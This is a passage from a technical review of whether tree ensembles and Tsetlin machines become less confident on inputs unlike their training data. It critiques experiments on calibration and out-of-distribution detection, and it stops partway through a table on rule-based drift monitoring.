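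The final version also covers 45 real data sets from a standard collection, all with only numerical features. Dey and colleagues rescaled each one so that the training example furthest from the origin was at distance 1. They drew 1,000 test points at random from spheres with radii from 1 to 5. Kernel density forests matched or beat the original forests' accuracy on average and were much better calibrated on the distant points. Two standard methods that only correct the scores improved calibration on familiar inputs but failed completely on distant ones.

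The measure of success somewhat favours kernel density forests. It is the average gap between a model's confidence and the frequency of the most common class, and these forests are designed so that their confidence returns to that frequency far from the training data. The experiment shows that this happens within a few multiples of the data's radius, which the proof does not guarantee. But random points on a sphere are much easier to recognise as unlike the training data than a patient with a rare disease.

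The same replacement works on neural networks. Dey and colleagues applied it to the last layers of an image network trained on CIFAR-10. Average confidence on images of house numbers fell from about 0.97 to about 0.11, close to the 0.10 of an even split over ten classes, while accuracy on familiar photographs fell only from 98.1% to 97.5%. A bump tied to the location of the data therefore lowered confidence in both models, whether or not the original model consisted of rules.

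Fitting the bumps takes a few minutes on a laptop, according to Dey and colleagues, but the method compares every pair of training examples, or about 50 million pairs for 10,000 examples. It also stores a centre and a width along every feature for each occupied cell, and there can be as many occupied cells as training examples. A million examples with 50 features could therefore require storing 100 million numbers. In the final version of their paper, Dey and colleagues describe this storage as a key limitation for very large data sets and suggest merging nearby cells.

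### Boosted trees

Gradient boosting combines trees by addition instead of voting. Each new tree is trained to correct the errors that remain, and its leaves contain numbers to add to the score. With two classes, $T$ trees and a learning rate $\epsilon$ that keeps each correction small, the score is

$$F(x) = \epsilon \sum_{t=1}^{T} \phi_t(x)$$

where $\phi_t(x)$ is the number in the leaf that the input reaches in tree $t$. The sigmoid function turns $F(x)$ into a probability. As with other rules that use fixed thresholds, the sum eventually stops changing as an input moves away. The constant it reaches can be large, though. If each of 100 trees adds 0.05 after the learning rate is taken into account, the score is 5 and the confidence stays at 0.993 for ever.

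Malinin, Prokhorenkova and Ustimenko (2020), in *Uncertainty in Gradient Boosting via Ensembles*, plotted uncertainty for a model using points from three interlocking spirals. Outside the data, uncertainty was high in some wide sectors and low in others, because the model's behaviour at the edge of the data continued outwards. The sectors of high uncertainty began where two classes met at the edge, much like the empty corners in the forest example.

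Malinin and colleagues then trained ten boosted models and measured their disagreement. In one artificial data set for predicting numbers, examples had two categorical features with nine possible values each, giving 81 combinations. They left a heart-shaped set of combinations out of the training data and included 1,000 examples of every other combination. The predicted noise for the missing combinations was arbitrary, but the models' disagreement distinguished them perfectly from the rest.

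With continuous features the separation was less clean, because the ten models' thresholds differed slightly, so the models also disagreed near the boundaries between classes. In both cases the disagreement was small compared with the estimated noise in the data. Averaging the models' probabilities therefore barely lowers the confidence on a strange input, and a user has to look at the disagreement separately.

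### Detecting strange rows in tables

Malinin and colleagues also tested these measures on eight classification data sets, including ones about incomes, advertising clicks and customer behaviour. Real unfamiliar rows were hard to obtain, so they made artificial ones by filling the numerical columns with values from an unrelated data set about songs or medical scans, and the categorical columns with random categories.

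The table gives the AUROC for separating these rows from ordinary test rows. The boosted models use a variant of boosting that adds random noise during training so that separately trained models differ. For the forests, disagreement is between ten parts of the same forest, each with 100 trees. The original measure in the "confidence" columns is entropy, which ranks inputs the same way as confidence when there are two classes.

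| Data set | One boosted model: confidence | Ten boosted models: disagreement | One forest: confidence | One forest: disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| Amazon | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Click | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Internet | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| KDD-Appetency | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| KDD-Churn | 0.57 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| KDD-Upselling | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
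| Kick | 0.37 | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.84 |

A single boosted model's confidence was close to useless for detecting strange rows on most of these data sets, and on Kick it tended to be higher for those rows. Forests did better on seven of the eight data sets. Each tree in a forest votes on the class, so disagreement among the trees lowers the forest's confidence. In a boosted model, trees correct the errors of earlier ones, so opposite contributions are normal and don't necessarily lower confidence.

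Disagreement between models was far more informative than confidence. For boosted trees, the one exception was Amazon. Disagreement between the parts of a forest also worked well. Large parts should disagree only slightly, but small differences are enough for a high AUROC if they are larger for strange rows than for ordinary ones.

Training ten boosted models takes a lot of computation, so Malinin and colleagues also extracted ten from a single model by taking its running total after 550 trees, after 600, and so on up to 1,000. These partial models closely resemble one another, but their disagreement still had an average AUROC of 0.84 on the eight data sets. It was much weaker when the models predicted numbers, and often no better than chance.

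*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) compares boosted trees with neural networks on problems with ordered classes, such as ratings. Epistemic uncertainty detected unfamiliar inputs clearly better than the other measures on every data set for ensembles of plain neural networks, but it was not always the best for ensembles of boosted trees. The paper's tentative explanation is that networks extend their decision function beyond the training data and become highly confident there, so their estimate of noise is low on unfamiliar inputs, while trees send such inputs to leaves with mixed classes, which raises the estimate of noise as well.

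This is compatible with the pure outer leaves described above, because a row with scrambled values can end up in a mixed leaf in the middle of the space, while a row that is extreme in the direction of one class is more likely to reach a pure leaf. Malinin and colleagues used scrambled artificial rows, which may have been easier for trees to detect than a row with a single mistyped income.

Some methods train trees to detect unfamiliar inputs. *Learning Decision Trees as Amortized Structure Inference* (2025) describes a method that samples trees from a learned distribution and, for this task, uses only examples of the normal classes. Single sampled trees generally detected unfamiliar inputs better than existing methods, often by a significant margin. This result does not make the usual leaf frequencies more trustworthy, because separating normal from abnormal inputs is a different task from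 estimating confidence in a class.

*Multivariate Uncertainty Quantification with Tomographic Quantile Forests* (2025) argues instead that forests and boosted trees are poorly suited to measuring epistemic uncertainty at all, because trees are poor extrapolators by construction. That seems too strong, since disagreement detected most of the scrambled rows. But it is right about inputs like (100, 100) in the forest example. Every tree that separates the two classes, on either feature, predicts B there, so adding more such trees would make the vote more lopsided or leave it unanimous.

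## How does a Tsetlin machine compute its confidence, and does it fall outside the data?

A Tsetlin machine computes its confidence from the votes of its rules, much as a random forest does from the votes of its trees. But while every tree votes on every input, a rule votes only when it matches the input, and some rules vote against a class. On an unfamiliar input, the votes can therefore cancel out, or no rule may match, and with two classes either outcome gives a confidence of 0.5. Helin and colleagues found scores near 0.5 outside the training data in one experiment, but the learning procedure does not guarantee this, and a different setting of the same machine raised the scores.

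### How the machine builds its rules

*The Tsetlin Machine* (Granmo, 2018) describes a classifier built from Tsetlin automata, simple learning devices that M. L. Tsetlin developed in the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. Each automaton is a counter that controls whether one rule includes one literal. A literal is a yes-or-no feature or its negation, such as "x is at least 6" or "x is below 6". For example, if the counter runs from 1 to 10, the rule includes the literal only when the counter is at 6 or above.

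A clause is a rule that joins all its included literals with AND. Ten features give 20 literals, so each clause has 20 automata. A clause that includes "x is at least 6" and "y is below 3" matches an input only when both are true, and otherwise casts no vote. A clause with no literals would match every input, so Granmo's algorithm removes such clauses after training.

Half of the clauses vote for a class and half vote against it. In the version that Helin and colleagues used, each clause also has a weight. The class sum is the total weight of the matching clauses for the class minus the total weight of those against it:

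$$v(x) = \sum_{j} w_j^+ C_j^+(x) - \sum_{j} w_j^- C_j^-(x)$$

Here $C_j(x)$ is 1 if clause $j$ matches the input and 0 otherwise. If the matching clauses have weights of 5, 3 and 2 for the class and 4 against it, the class sum is 6. With two classes, the machine predicts the class if the sum is positive and the other class if it is negative. With more classes, each has its own sum, and the machine predicts the class with the largest.

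### Two kinds of feedback

Training presents labelled examples one at a time and moves the counters. For a clause that votes for the class, an example of that class can trigger Type I feedback:

- If the clause matches the example, the counters of true literals move up one step, and those of false literals move down one step with probability $1/s$. This tends to make the clause more specific.
- If the clause does not match, every counter moves down one step with probability $1/s$. This gradually removes conditions, so the clause matches more inputs.

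An example of another class can trigger Type II feedback, which corrects clauses that wrongly match it. This feedback moves the counter of each excluded literal that is false for the example up one step. Once the clause includes one of these literals, it no longer matches that example. For a clause that votes against the class, the two kinds of feedback swap roles.

The constant $s$, called the specificity, controls how readily a clause drops its conditions (literals). Granmo (2022), in *An Introduction to Tsetlin Machines*, calculates its effect on a literal that is true for only 10% of a class and does not help distinguish that class from others. In a clause with no other literals and a counter with four positions, the long-run probability of including the literal is 0.04 when $s = 1$ and 0.87 when $s = 15$.

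A second constant, the target $T$, limits the class sum $v$ during training. Any sum above $T$ counts as $T$, and any sum below $-T$ counts as $-T$. On an example of the class, each clause for the class gets Type I feedback with probability $\frac{1}{2}(1 - v/T)$. On an example of another class, it gets Type II feedback with probability $\frac{1}{2}(1 + v/T)$. If $T$ is 100, the probability of feedback on an example of the class is 0.5 at a sum of 0, 0.2 at a sum of 60, and zero at 100. Once enough clauses recognise a pattern, examples of it therefore stop producing feedback, and the remaining clauses can learn other patterns.

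### From votes to a probability

Helin and colleagues derive a probability from the balance between the two kinds of feedback. Suppose that an input belongs to the class with probability $p$. Type I feedback tends to raise its class sum and requires an example labelled with the class, which occurs with probability $p$. Type II feedback tends to lower the sum and requires the other label, which occurs with probability $1 - p$. The two are equally frequent when

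$$\left(1 - \frac{v}{T}\right) p = \left(1 + \frac{v}{T}\right)(1 - p)$$

Multiplying out gives a term $-pv/T$ on both sides. Cancelling it leaves

$$v = T(2p - 1), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{v}{T}\right)$$

With $T = 2000$ and $p = 0.9$, the sum should settle at 1,600, where Type I feedback (probability $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$) and Type II feedback (probability $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$) are equally likely. If the sum were 1,000, the probabilities would be 0.225 and 0.075, so the sum would tend to rise.

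The right-hand formula gives the machine's probability score. A score of 0.9 means 0.9 confidence in the class, and a score of 0.1 means 0.9 confidence in the other class.

The argument depends on both kinds of feedback changing the sum by the same amount, which the learning rules do not ensure. If each Type II event lowered the sum twice as much as each Type I event raised it, an input with $p = 0.9$ would settle at a score of about 0.82. Helin and colleagues also derive the formula by rescaling the range from $-T$ to $T$ to run from 0 to 1. Any vote with fixed limits can be rescaled this way, so this derivation is not evidence that the result is a probability.

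More importantly, the balance exists only for inputs that receive training feedback. An input that never occurs in training receives none, so nothing pushes its sum towards 0 or any other value. Its sum depends on clauses that training adjusted for other inputs.

The earlier example with one feature shows that a trained Tsetlin machine can be fully confident far outside its training data. The training examples lay between 2 and 10, with class A below 6 and class B from 6 upwards. Suppose ten clauses vote for B if $x$ is at least 6, ten vote against B if $x$ is below 6, each has a weight of 10, and $T$ is 100. The sum is then 100 for every example of B and −100 for every example of A. All feedback probabilities are therefore zero, so training makes no further changes. At $x = 50$, the ten clauses for B still match, none vote against it, and the confidence in B is 1.

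If the clauses for B also required $x$ to be below 11, the machine would classify the training examples just as well, and training would again stop. But no clause would match at $x = 50$, so the confidence there would be 0.5. The feedback cannot push the machine towards either version, because they differ only where there are no examples.

### Tests where the probability is known

To check the formula, Helin and colleagues trained machines on 100 copies of one pattern with three yes-or-no features. They used 20 clauses, $T = 2000$ and $s = 1$, and repeated the experiment with eleven values of $p$ from 0 to 1. Each class sum started from zero, approached a level that depended on $p$, and then oscillated around it. Scores calculated from the average sum over the last 200 passes through the data were close to the true probabilities.

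A second experiment used all eight combinations of three features, and each combination had its own probability of belonging to the class. For example, the probability was 1 for 111, 0.9 for 110, 0.1 for 001 and 0 for 000.

The class sums ranked the patterns in the same order for $s = 1$, 2 and 5, but their levels and the size of their oscillations changed. The machine had fewer distinct clauses when $s$ was smaller (6, 15 and 22 for the three settings). Helin and colleagues suggest that when several patterns share a clause, feedback on one pattern also changes the sums of the others, so the simple balance for a single input no longer determines its score. All eight possible inputs were in the training data, so there was no unfamiliar input to test.

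In a follow-up, Shende, Helin and colleagues (2026), in *Loss-Guided Tsetlin Machines*, describe the standard update rule as heuristic and replace it with one that minimises an explicit loss. They measured the expected calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, on six collections of real data. Zero would be perfect. The right-hand column shows machines that they trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for neural classifiers:

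| Data | Standard machine | Machine trained with cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.006 | 0.002 |
| Pictures of clothing | 0.026 | 0.005 |
| News articles | 0.065 | 0.011 |
| Film reviews | 0.093 | 0.014 |
| Attributes of faces | 0.146 | 0.030 |
| Emotions in short texts | 0.160 | 0.014 |

The standard machine's score was therefore accurate on digits but much less accurate on harder data. One likely reason is that a real input usually occurs only once in training, with one label. Even if a film review is ambiguous, the feedback pushes its sum towards $T$ or $-T$, as if $p$ were exactly 1 or 0. On the film reviews, the standard machine reached 100% training accuracy within a few passes but only 85.5% accuracy on new reviews.

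The experiments show that the score need not be an accurate probability, even on inputs like those the machine received feedback on during training. Because the test sets were all ordinary, the errors do not show how the score behaves on unfamiliar inputs.

### The two half-moons

The evidence about confidence outside the data comes from a standard artificial data set with two continuous features. Its points form two interlocking, slightly overlapping half-moons, one for each class. Helin and colleagues trained a Tsetlin machine with 1,000 clauses, $T = 10{,}000$ and $s = 1.1$ for 15 passes over 1,000 points, split equally between the classes. For comparison, they trained a neural network with one hidden layer of 32 ReLU units and a sigmoid output.

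A Tsetlin machine needs yes-or-no features, so the range of each feature was divided into 64 equal bins and values were converted to bits with a thermometer encoding. Each bin has a bit that is 1 if the value is at least the bin's threshold. Each feature also got one extra bit, with its threshold at the largest value in the training data. A value below the training range is therefore encoded as all zeros, and a value above it as all ones.

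They then calculated both models' scores on a grid of points covering the data and the surrounding area, and plotted the scores as colours. The machine was confident near the training points, with scores close to 0 or 1. Its scores were closer to 0.5 where the half-moons meet, as they should be. Outside the data, its scores were also close to 0.5, while the network's predictions stayed confident.

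The network's behaviour is expected if its inputs were the two coordinates, because the theorem of Hein and colleagues then applies. The Tsetlin machine's result is more interesting, because a decision tree would have had to assign each outside point to one of its leaves, and a forest's trees could easily have agreed there.

But the result is one plot of one machine in two dimensions. Helin and colleagues do not report an average confidence, an AUROC or a comparison between repeated runs, any of which would show how much the low scores depend on chance. Training is random, and they acknowledge that scores keep oscillating from one pass to the next. They suggest averaging an input's scores over several passes, which makes prediction slower. *The Probabilistic Tsetlin Machine* (Abeyrathna, El Mekkaoui and colleagues, 2024) builds such variation into the model by sampling the automata's states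 for each prediction.

### What the encoding contributes

The thermometer encoding represents all values beyond the maximum identically. With thresholds at 2, 4, 6 and 8 and an extra bit for a maximum of 10, the number 7 becomes 11100, while 10, 50 and a million all become 11111. The Tsetlin machine receives the same input for 50 and a million, so it cannot grow more confident between them.

In the half-moon experiment, each feature has only 66 possible codes: one for values below the training range, 64 for the bins within it, and one for values at or above the maximum. Two features therefore have 66 × 66, or 4,356, combinations, and only 260 of these cover the infinite area around the training range. All points beyond a given corner of that range share one code and so one score. A large area beyond a corner with a score near 0.5 is therefore the result for a single input, which is less evidence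 than its size may suggest.

Helin and colleagues do not say which features the network received. They describe the encoding as a way to make the data usable for the Tsetlin machine, so the network probably received the raw coordinates. If so, the two models differed in both inputs and structure, and the plots cannot separate the effects of these differences.

The obvious control would be a neural network trained on the same bits. Its confidence could not grow without limit either, because every bit stays between 0 and 1. It would level off as soon as an input left the training range, though not necessarily at 0.5. The bit for the maximum is 0 for almost every training example, so training would barely change the weights on that bit from their random starting values. The network's score above the range would therefore probably be close to its score at the edge.

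When an input falls below the training range, a bit that was always 1 in training becomes 0, which could shift the score in either direction. If a neural network given the same encoding also returned to about 0.5, the encoding would explain the result. If the network remained confident, the clauses or the way the machine counts them would be the better explanation.

The extra bit lets a clause in the Tsetlin machine distinguish a value of a million from one in the highest bin, but only if the clause includes the corresponding literal. Without the bit, both values would have the same code, and the machine would have to treat the million like a value from the training range.

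### Is 0.5 a conflict or a lack of votes?

A score of 0.5 outside the data could result from conflict or ignorance, and only ignorance suggests that the machine found nothing familiar.

Helin and colleagues also plotted how many clauses for and against the class match in each region, on a scale from 0 to 500. These counts are the right measurement for telling the two cases apart, but they do not discuss them for regions outside the data. They tentatively explain the scores by suggesting that literals for the outside regions appear very rarely in the clauses because they do little to separate the classes.

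That explanation suggests that low confidence outside the data comes more from conflicting votes than from too few clauses matching. A clause stops matching at the edge of the data only if it includes a literal that becomes false there. If such boundary literals are rare, many clauses should still match outside the data, and their votes would have to cancel for the score to be near 0.5. Ordinary literals stop some of the other clauses from matching. For example, "below 6" is false for every large value, so different clauses stop matching in each direction.

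The clause counts beyond the upper left and lower right corners of the data would be the most informative place to check this. One half-moon arches across the upper left and the other dips across the lower right, so beyond those corners both features indicate the same class, and clauses with few conditions should mostly agree. Such clauses are likely to conflict beyond the upper right and lower left corners, where the two features indicate different classes.

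The formula also allows a case where only a few clauses match and all of them agree. With 500 clauses for the class, 500 against it and $T = 10{,}000$, the clauses for the class need an average weight of at least 20 to reach the target. If 50 clauses of that weight match an input outside the training data and no opposing clauses match, the sum is 1,000 and the score is 0.55, whereas confidence measured by the share of the vote would be 1.

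Because a Tsetlin machine divides the class sum, which is the net vote of its clauses, by a fixed target, it is confident only if enough clauses match and mostly agree. Helin and colleagues mention a sigmoid as an alternative but prefer this linear formula because it follows from the learning rule. If they had applied a sigmoid directly to the class sum, as they did to the network's output, a sum of just 10 would have given a confidence of 0.99995 instead of 0.5005.

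Counting all matching clauses, for and against, would help to distinguish conflicting votes from a lack of votes. If 200 clauses match on each side, the count is 400, while it is zero if nothing matches. In *Measuring the Novelty of Natural Language Text using the Conjunctive Clauses*, Bhattarai, Granmo and Jiao use such counts to detect texts on new topics. But a high count does not prove that an input is familiar, because open-ended clauses can match unfamiliar inputs too.

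The count also depends on the requirement that every literal in a clause be true. *Fuzzy-Pattern Tsetlin Machine* (Hnilov, 2025) relaxes this requirement so that a clause loses one vote for each false literal instead of losing all its votes at once. In one test with 20% noise, this variant was right 85% of the time, compared with 20% for the standard machine. But the change would weaken the effect of a boundary literal. If that were the only false literal, a standard clause would cast no votes, while a fuzzy clause that starts with 20 votes would still cast 19.

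### How the specificity changes the result

Helin and colleagues report that a larger $s$ tended to raise the scores outside the data. They attribute this to clauses with more literals, which more often include literals for the boundaries. These literals have the same value for every training example, so they do not affect accuracy on the training data. Helin and colleagues therefore recommend a small $s$ for applications like this one.

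The feedback rules show why a larger $s$ adds boundary literals. Take a literal that is true for every training example, such as "x is at least the minimum". Type II feedback never changes its counter, because it acts only on false literals. Suppose that the clause matches a share $m$ of the examples that trigger Type I feedback. On each of these examples, the counter moves up with probability $m$ and down with probability $(1 - m)/s$, so it tends to rise if

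$$m > \frac{1}{1 + s}$$

The clause tends to keep the literal only if it matches more than about 48% of those examples when $s = 1.1$, or about 5% when $s = 20$. In Granmo's original version, true literals of a matching clause move up only with probability $(s-1)/s$, so the condition is $m > 1/s$, which raises the first threshold to about 91% and leaves the second at about 5%.

However, adding this kind of literal should make clauses stop matching outside the data. If every clause had limits on all sides, none would match there and the score would be exactly 0.5. More boundary literals should then lower confidence, but Helin and colleagues observed the opposite, so their explanation needs another step.

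Boundary literals may limit some clauses and not others, which can raise confidence by removing a conflict between clauses. Suppose that 200 clauses for the class and 200 against it match at a point outside the training data, each with a weight of 20. Their votes cancel, so the score is 0.5. If boundary literals stop 150 of the clauses against the class from matching but none of those for it, the sum becomes 3,000 and the score rises to 0.65.

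A clause may also come to include a literal that is false for every training example, such as "x is below the minimum". When a clause matches an example of the wrong class, Type II feedback moves the counters of all its excluded false literals, this one among them, towards inclusion. Once the clause includes this literal, it matches no training example, but it can still match inputs below the training range and vote on them. Type I feedback would eventually remove the literal, but each step towards removal has a probability of only $1/s$, so such clauses last longer when $s$ is larger.

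Neither possibility has direct experimental support, but counting the boundary literals in the trained clauses could test both. The reported effect of $s$ already limits what the half-moon test can establish, because machines with a larger $s$ were more confident outside the data even though they were still Tsetlin machines with readable clauses. Developers also usually choose $s$ for its accuracy on familiar inputs, and that value may not give low confidence elsewhere.

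### Photographs

Helin and colleagues also trained a Tsetlin machine on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Its clauses describe patches of 3 by 3 pixels, with eight brightness levels for each colour. With 2,000 clauses per class, $T = 20{,}000$ and $s = 20$, it classified 65% of the test photographs correctly. Reducing $s$ to 1.2, close to the value in the half-moon test, lowered the accuracy to 63%.

With ten classes, the machine has ten class sums and ten scores, each for one class against all the others. These scores need not add to one. The highest score was usually large, even though more than a third of the predictions were wrong. Helin and colleagues therefore divide the highest score by the sum of all ten. For one photograph of a ship, the class sums for ship and automobile both exceeded $T$, so both scores were 1, but the normalised score was 0.389.

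The normalised score was useful for deciding when the machine should abstain. Of the 10,000 test photographs, 1,231 had a score of at least 0.6, and the machine classified 93.2% of them correctly. It classified roughly 61% of the rest correctly. A user who can have a person classify most of the photographs could therefore rely on the machine for the remaining 12%.

All 10,000 photographs in this test come from the same collection as the training data and belong to the same ten classes. Among them, the machine's errors tend to have lower scores, which is also true of ordinary neural networks. The result does not show what the score would be for an OOD input, such as a house number or a picture of noise.

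The clause counts varied among familiar photographs too. In the machine with $s = 20$, the 40 test photographs that matched the fewest clauses were more diffuse and had less contrast than the 40 that matched the most. With $s = 1.2$, the photographs with low counts had fewer details and were closer to a single colour. Helin and colleagues suggest that this happens because the pixels of a low-contrast photograph fall into only a few of the brightness levels. An ordinary photograph can therefore have a low count because of how it is encoded, and a sharp picture of an unknown object might well match many clauses.

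The normalisation could even hide that an input fits none of the classes. Suppose a photograph of a house number scores 0.01 for nine of the classes and 0.2 for the tenth. Each score on its own implies that the photograph probably does not belong to that class. But normalisation divides 0.2 by the total of 0.29, which gives 0.69, so the photograph would pass the threshold of 0.6.

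## Do other experiments with rule-based models support the claim?

Another experiment compared a Tsetlin machine with a neural network outside the training data, and partly supports the half-moon result of Helin and colleagues. It also tested a random forest and a Gaussian process, which gives some indication of whether rules explain the difference. Most other studies that use rules to detect unfamiliar inputs do not measure a classifier's confidence.

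### Sampling the rules

In an ordinary Tsetlin machine, each automaton is in one state at a time, so a clause either includes a literal or doesn't. The Probabilistic Tsetlin Machine of Abeyrathna and colleagues keeps a probability for every state of every automaton. Training starts with half the probability on the highest "exclude" state and half on the lowest "include" state. Feedback then shifts probability between neighbouring states instead of moving the automaton from one state to another.

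For example, an automaton has four states, of which the upper two mean "include", and their probabilities start at 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. If the clause matches an example of its class, the literal is true and the specificity $s$ is 4, Type I feedback moves $(s-1)/s$, or three quarters, of each state's probability up by one state. The probabilities become 0, 0.125, 0.5 and 0.375, so the probability of including the literal rises from 0.5 to 0.875.

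To classify an input, the machine draws a state for each automaton at random from these probabilities. The draws determine which literals each clause includes, and the clauses then vote as usual. Repeating this 100 times gives 100 slightly different sets of rules and 100 predictions. Abeyrathna and colleagues use the average of the predictions as the predicted probability and the standard deviation as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

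In principle, this sampling can reveal that an input is outside the training range. Suppose a clause includes the literal "x is at most 10" in 60% of the draws, and x is below 10 in every training example. The literal is true for all familiar inputs, so including it never changes how the clause votes on them. At $x = 50$ the literal is false, so the clause can match only in the 40% of draws that omit it, and the predictions vary between draws.

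However, the standard deviation also responds to noise. On a simple logic problem with two yes-or-no features, the state probabilities settled clearly on "include" or "exclude" when the labels were correct, but spread out when Abeyrathna and colleagues reversed 30% of the labels. More examples with the same noise would keep giving contradictory feedback, so this spread would presumably persist, whereas epistemic uncertainty about such a simple problem should nearly vanish with enough data.

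### Four models on one data set

The main test used 1,000 labelled points with two features and two classes, and 2,000 test points scattered over a wider range. Abeyrathna and colleagues compared their machine with a Gaussian process, a neural network with Monte Carlo dropout and a random forest, using 100 samples per prediction. They measured total uncertainty by the entropy of the average prediction and epistemic uncertainty by the standard deviation. Outside the training data, the models behaved as follows:

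| Model | Total uncertainty | Epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic Tsetlin Machine | High | High, but lower where one class dominated |
| Gaussian process | High | High |
| Network with Monte Carlo dropout | High only along its decision boundary | High only along its decision boundary |
| Random forest | High in some empty regions, low in others | High in some empty regions, low in others |

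The network learned a straight boundary and was confident almost everywhere else. The forest divided the plane into four blocks. It was uncertain in the blocks without training data but stayed confident in the others, even well beyond their data. The two-feature forest described earlier has the same pattern.

In these results, having rules did not determine whether a model was uncertain outside its training data. The rule-based forest was confident in some empty regions, and the Gaussian process, which has no rules, was uncertain outside the data. The Gaussian process relies on similarity to the training points, which is a more direct reason for it to be uncertain far from them.

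The Tsetlin machine's epistemic uncertainty was highest in empty regions where the feature values were associated with conflicting classes, and lower in empty regions where one class dominated. This suggests that much of the uncertainty came from conflict between clauses, which also seems likely in the half-moon test. Abeyrathna and colleagues see these patterns as an advantage because they make the machine's uncertainty easier to interpret, but they are a weakness for a user who wants a warning about missing data.

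The standard deviation can also be low when the machine has no evidence about an input. If no clause matches in any of the 100 draws, the net vote is zero every time. If the machine converts a zero vote to 0.5, all 100 predictions are the same and their standard deviation is zero. The average is still 0.5, so total uncertainty is as high as possible, but the usual decomposition would count all of it as noise.

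Abeyrathna and colleagues show only coloured surfaces for one artificial data set and report no AUROC or average confidence outside the data. They also do not describe how they converted the two features into yes-or-no ones, so the encoding may have contributed to the result, as it may have in the half-moon test.

They then tested the four models on Iris, a data set of 150 flowers from three species, using 80% of it for training. The expected calibration error was 0.0099 for the Tsetlin machine, 0.0063 for the Gaussian process, 0.0100 for the network and 0.0074 for the forest. With only 30 test flowers, one mistake changes the accuracy by 3.3 percentage points, so these differences of less than half a point mean little. The Tsetlin machine and the network had almost identical calibration errors here, although they behaved very differently outside the training data in the previous test.

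In *Target-confidence Recourse Using tSeTlin machines* (2026), other researchers use the Probabilistic Tsetlin Machine, along with the ordinary version, as a core component of a recourse method. Such methods look for changes to an input that would change the decision, such as a higher income for a refused loan applicant. The search can easily reach combinations of features that were absent from training, and one experiment on artificial data is weak evidence that the machine's confidence can be trusted there.

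### Counting clauses that match a text

A text on a new topic is a harder case for rules, because each word is either present or absent and no value can be out of range. Bhattarai and colleagues investigated whether such texts match fewer clauses. They argue that uncertainty in the class probabilities measures how close an input is to the decision boundary, and so misses new inputs far from it. They therefore counted matching clauses both for and against each class, instead of using the net vote, on which a Tsetlin machine's confidence depends.

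The number of matching clauses can drop sharply while the classifier's confidence barely changes. In an example they made up, a familiar text matches 6 clauses for the first class and 3 against it, and 3 for the second class and 5 against it. A text on a new topic matches 2, 1, 1 and 2 respectively. The total falls from 17 to 6, and the net vote for the first class falls from 3 to 1. With a target $T$ of 25, the value in their experiments, the probability score for that class would fall only from 0.56 to 0.52.

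For each of five collections, Bhattarai and colleagues trained a machine with 5,000 clauses on two known classes and treated a third class as new. They gave the clause counts to a second classifier, which had to decide whether a text was known or new. The best choice for this second step was a small neural network. They compared the accuracy of the whole system with that of seven other methods:

| Texts | Known classes | New class | Clause counts | Best rival |
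|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Computer graphics, gun politics | Baseball | 82.5% | 83.7% |
| Horror fiction | Edgar Allan Poe, H. P. Lovecraft | Mary Shelley | 63.2% | 62.7% |
| Film plots | Action, horror | Fantasy | 68.2% | 64.7% |
| Sports news | Cricket, football | Rugby | 89.5% | 83.5% |
| Scientific papers | Two broad fields | A third field | 70.4% | 79.2% |

Clause counts came first on three of the five collections, but on the horror fiction they scored not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The seven other methods were a local outlier factor, feature bagging, histogram-based outlier detection, an isolation forest, average distance to the nearest neighbours, k-means clustering and a one-class support vector machine. None was a neural network, and the experiment did not include even the simple softmax baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel, so it provides no evidence that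 rules detect new topics better than a modern network.

The comparison also favoured the clause counts. The Tsetlin machine trained only on known classes, but the second classifier learned from labelled examples of both known and new texts. It was compared with clustering and outlier methods, which normally work without such labels. A bank's chatbot would not have labelled examples of every new request customers might make.

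A decision tree in the second step would keep the whole system readable, but it was much less accurate, at 53.4% to 84.2%, and beat the best rival only on sports news. Logistic regression, which applies a threshold to a weighted sum of the counts, reached 70.2% on sports news, compared with 89.5% for the neural network. If new texts differed only in matching fewer clauses, a threshold should work nearly as well as the neural network. The counts clearly differ for new topics, but the difference seems to be more complicated than a lower total.

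Negated words may be part of the reason. A clause that requires both "handguns" and "deaths" is unlikely to match an article about baseball, but one that only requires the word "virtual" to be absent matches that article and almost every other text. Such clauses resemble unbounded rules, because texts on any subject can satisfy them. Shared vocabulary causes a different problem, which Bhattarai and colleagues mention for the scientific papers. A paper from a new field may contain many of the words that the clauses require.

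A follow-up paper, *Word-level Human Interpretable Scoring Mechanism for Novel Text Detection Using Tsetlin Machines* (Bhattarai, Granmo and Jiao, 2021), scores individual words. A word's score is its relative frequency in clauses that characterise new texts divided by its relative frequency in clauses that characterise known ones. If "rugby" makes up 4% of the words in the first group and 0.5% in the second, its score is 8. The scores can help explain what is new about a text, but the machine trains on both known and new texts, so they do not show how the machine responds to a topic absent from training.

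### Monitoring groups of inputs

A set of rules can also be used to detect that conditions have changed since training, even if its confidence doesn't reflect the change. De Bernardi, Narteni and colleagues (2024), in *Rule-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, count how often each rule matches within a large group of inputs. Their method raises an alarm if the pattern of matches differs too much from the patterns in the training data.

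One of their measures adds up the differences over all $N$ rules:

$$d = \sum_{r=1}^{N} \left| h_r^{\text{train}} - h_r^{\text{new}} \right|$$

Here $h_r$ is the share of inputs in a group that match rule $r$. De Bernardi and colleagues took 50 groups of 5,000 training examples and measured the distance between every pair to get a normal range of distances. A new group triggers an alarm if its distances to most of the training groups fall outside that range. The full method also uses other measures of difference, and it flags the group if any one measure triggers an alarm.

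They tested it on three problems. In the first, a model trained on one set of aircraft engines had to predict faults in three other sets. In the second, a model predicted collisions in a convoy of connected vehicles, and the delays in communication became longer than in training. In the third, a model had to detect hidden traffic in a computer network, and the hidden application changed from file sharing to remote login. The distances were:

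| Problem | Between training groups | Between training and new groups |
|---|---|---|
| Engines, most similar set | 0.09–0.20 | 1.16–1.40 |
| Engines, other two sets | 0.09–0.20 | 3.16–3.26 |
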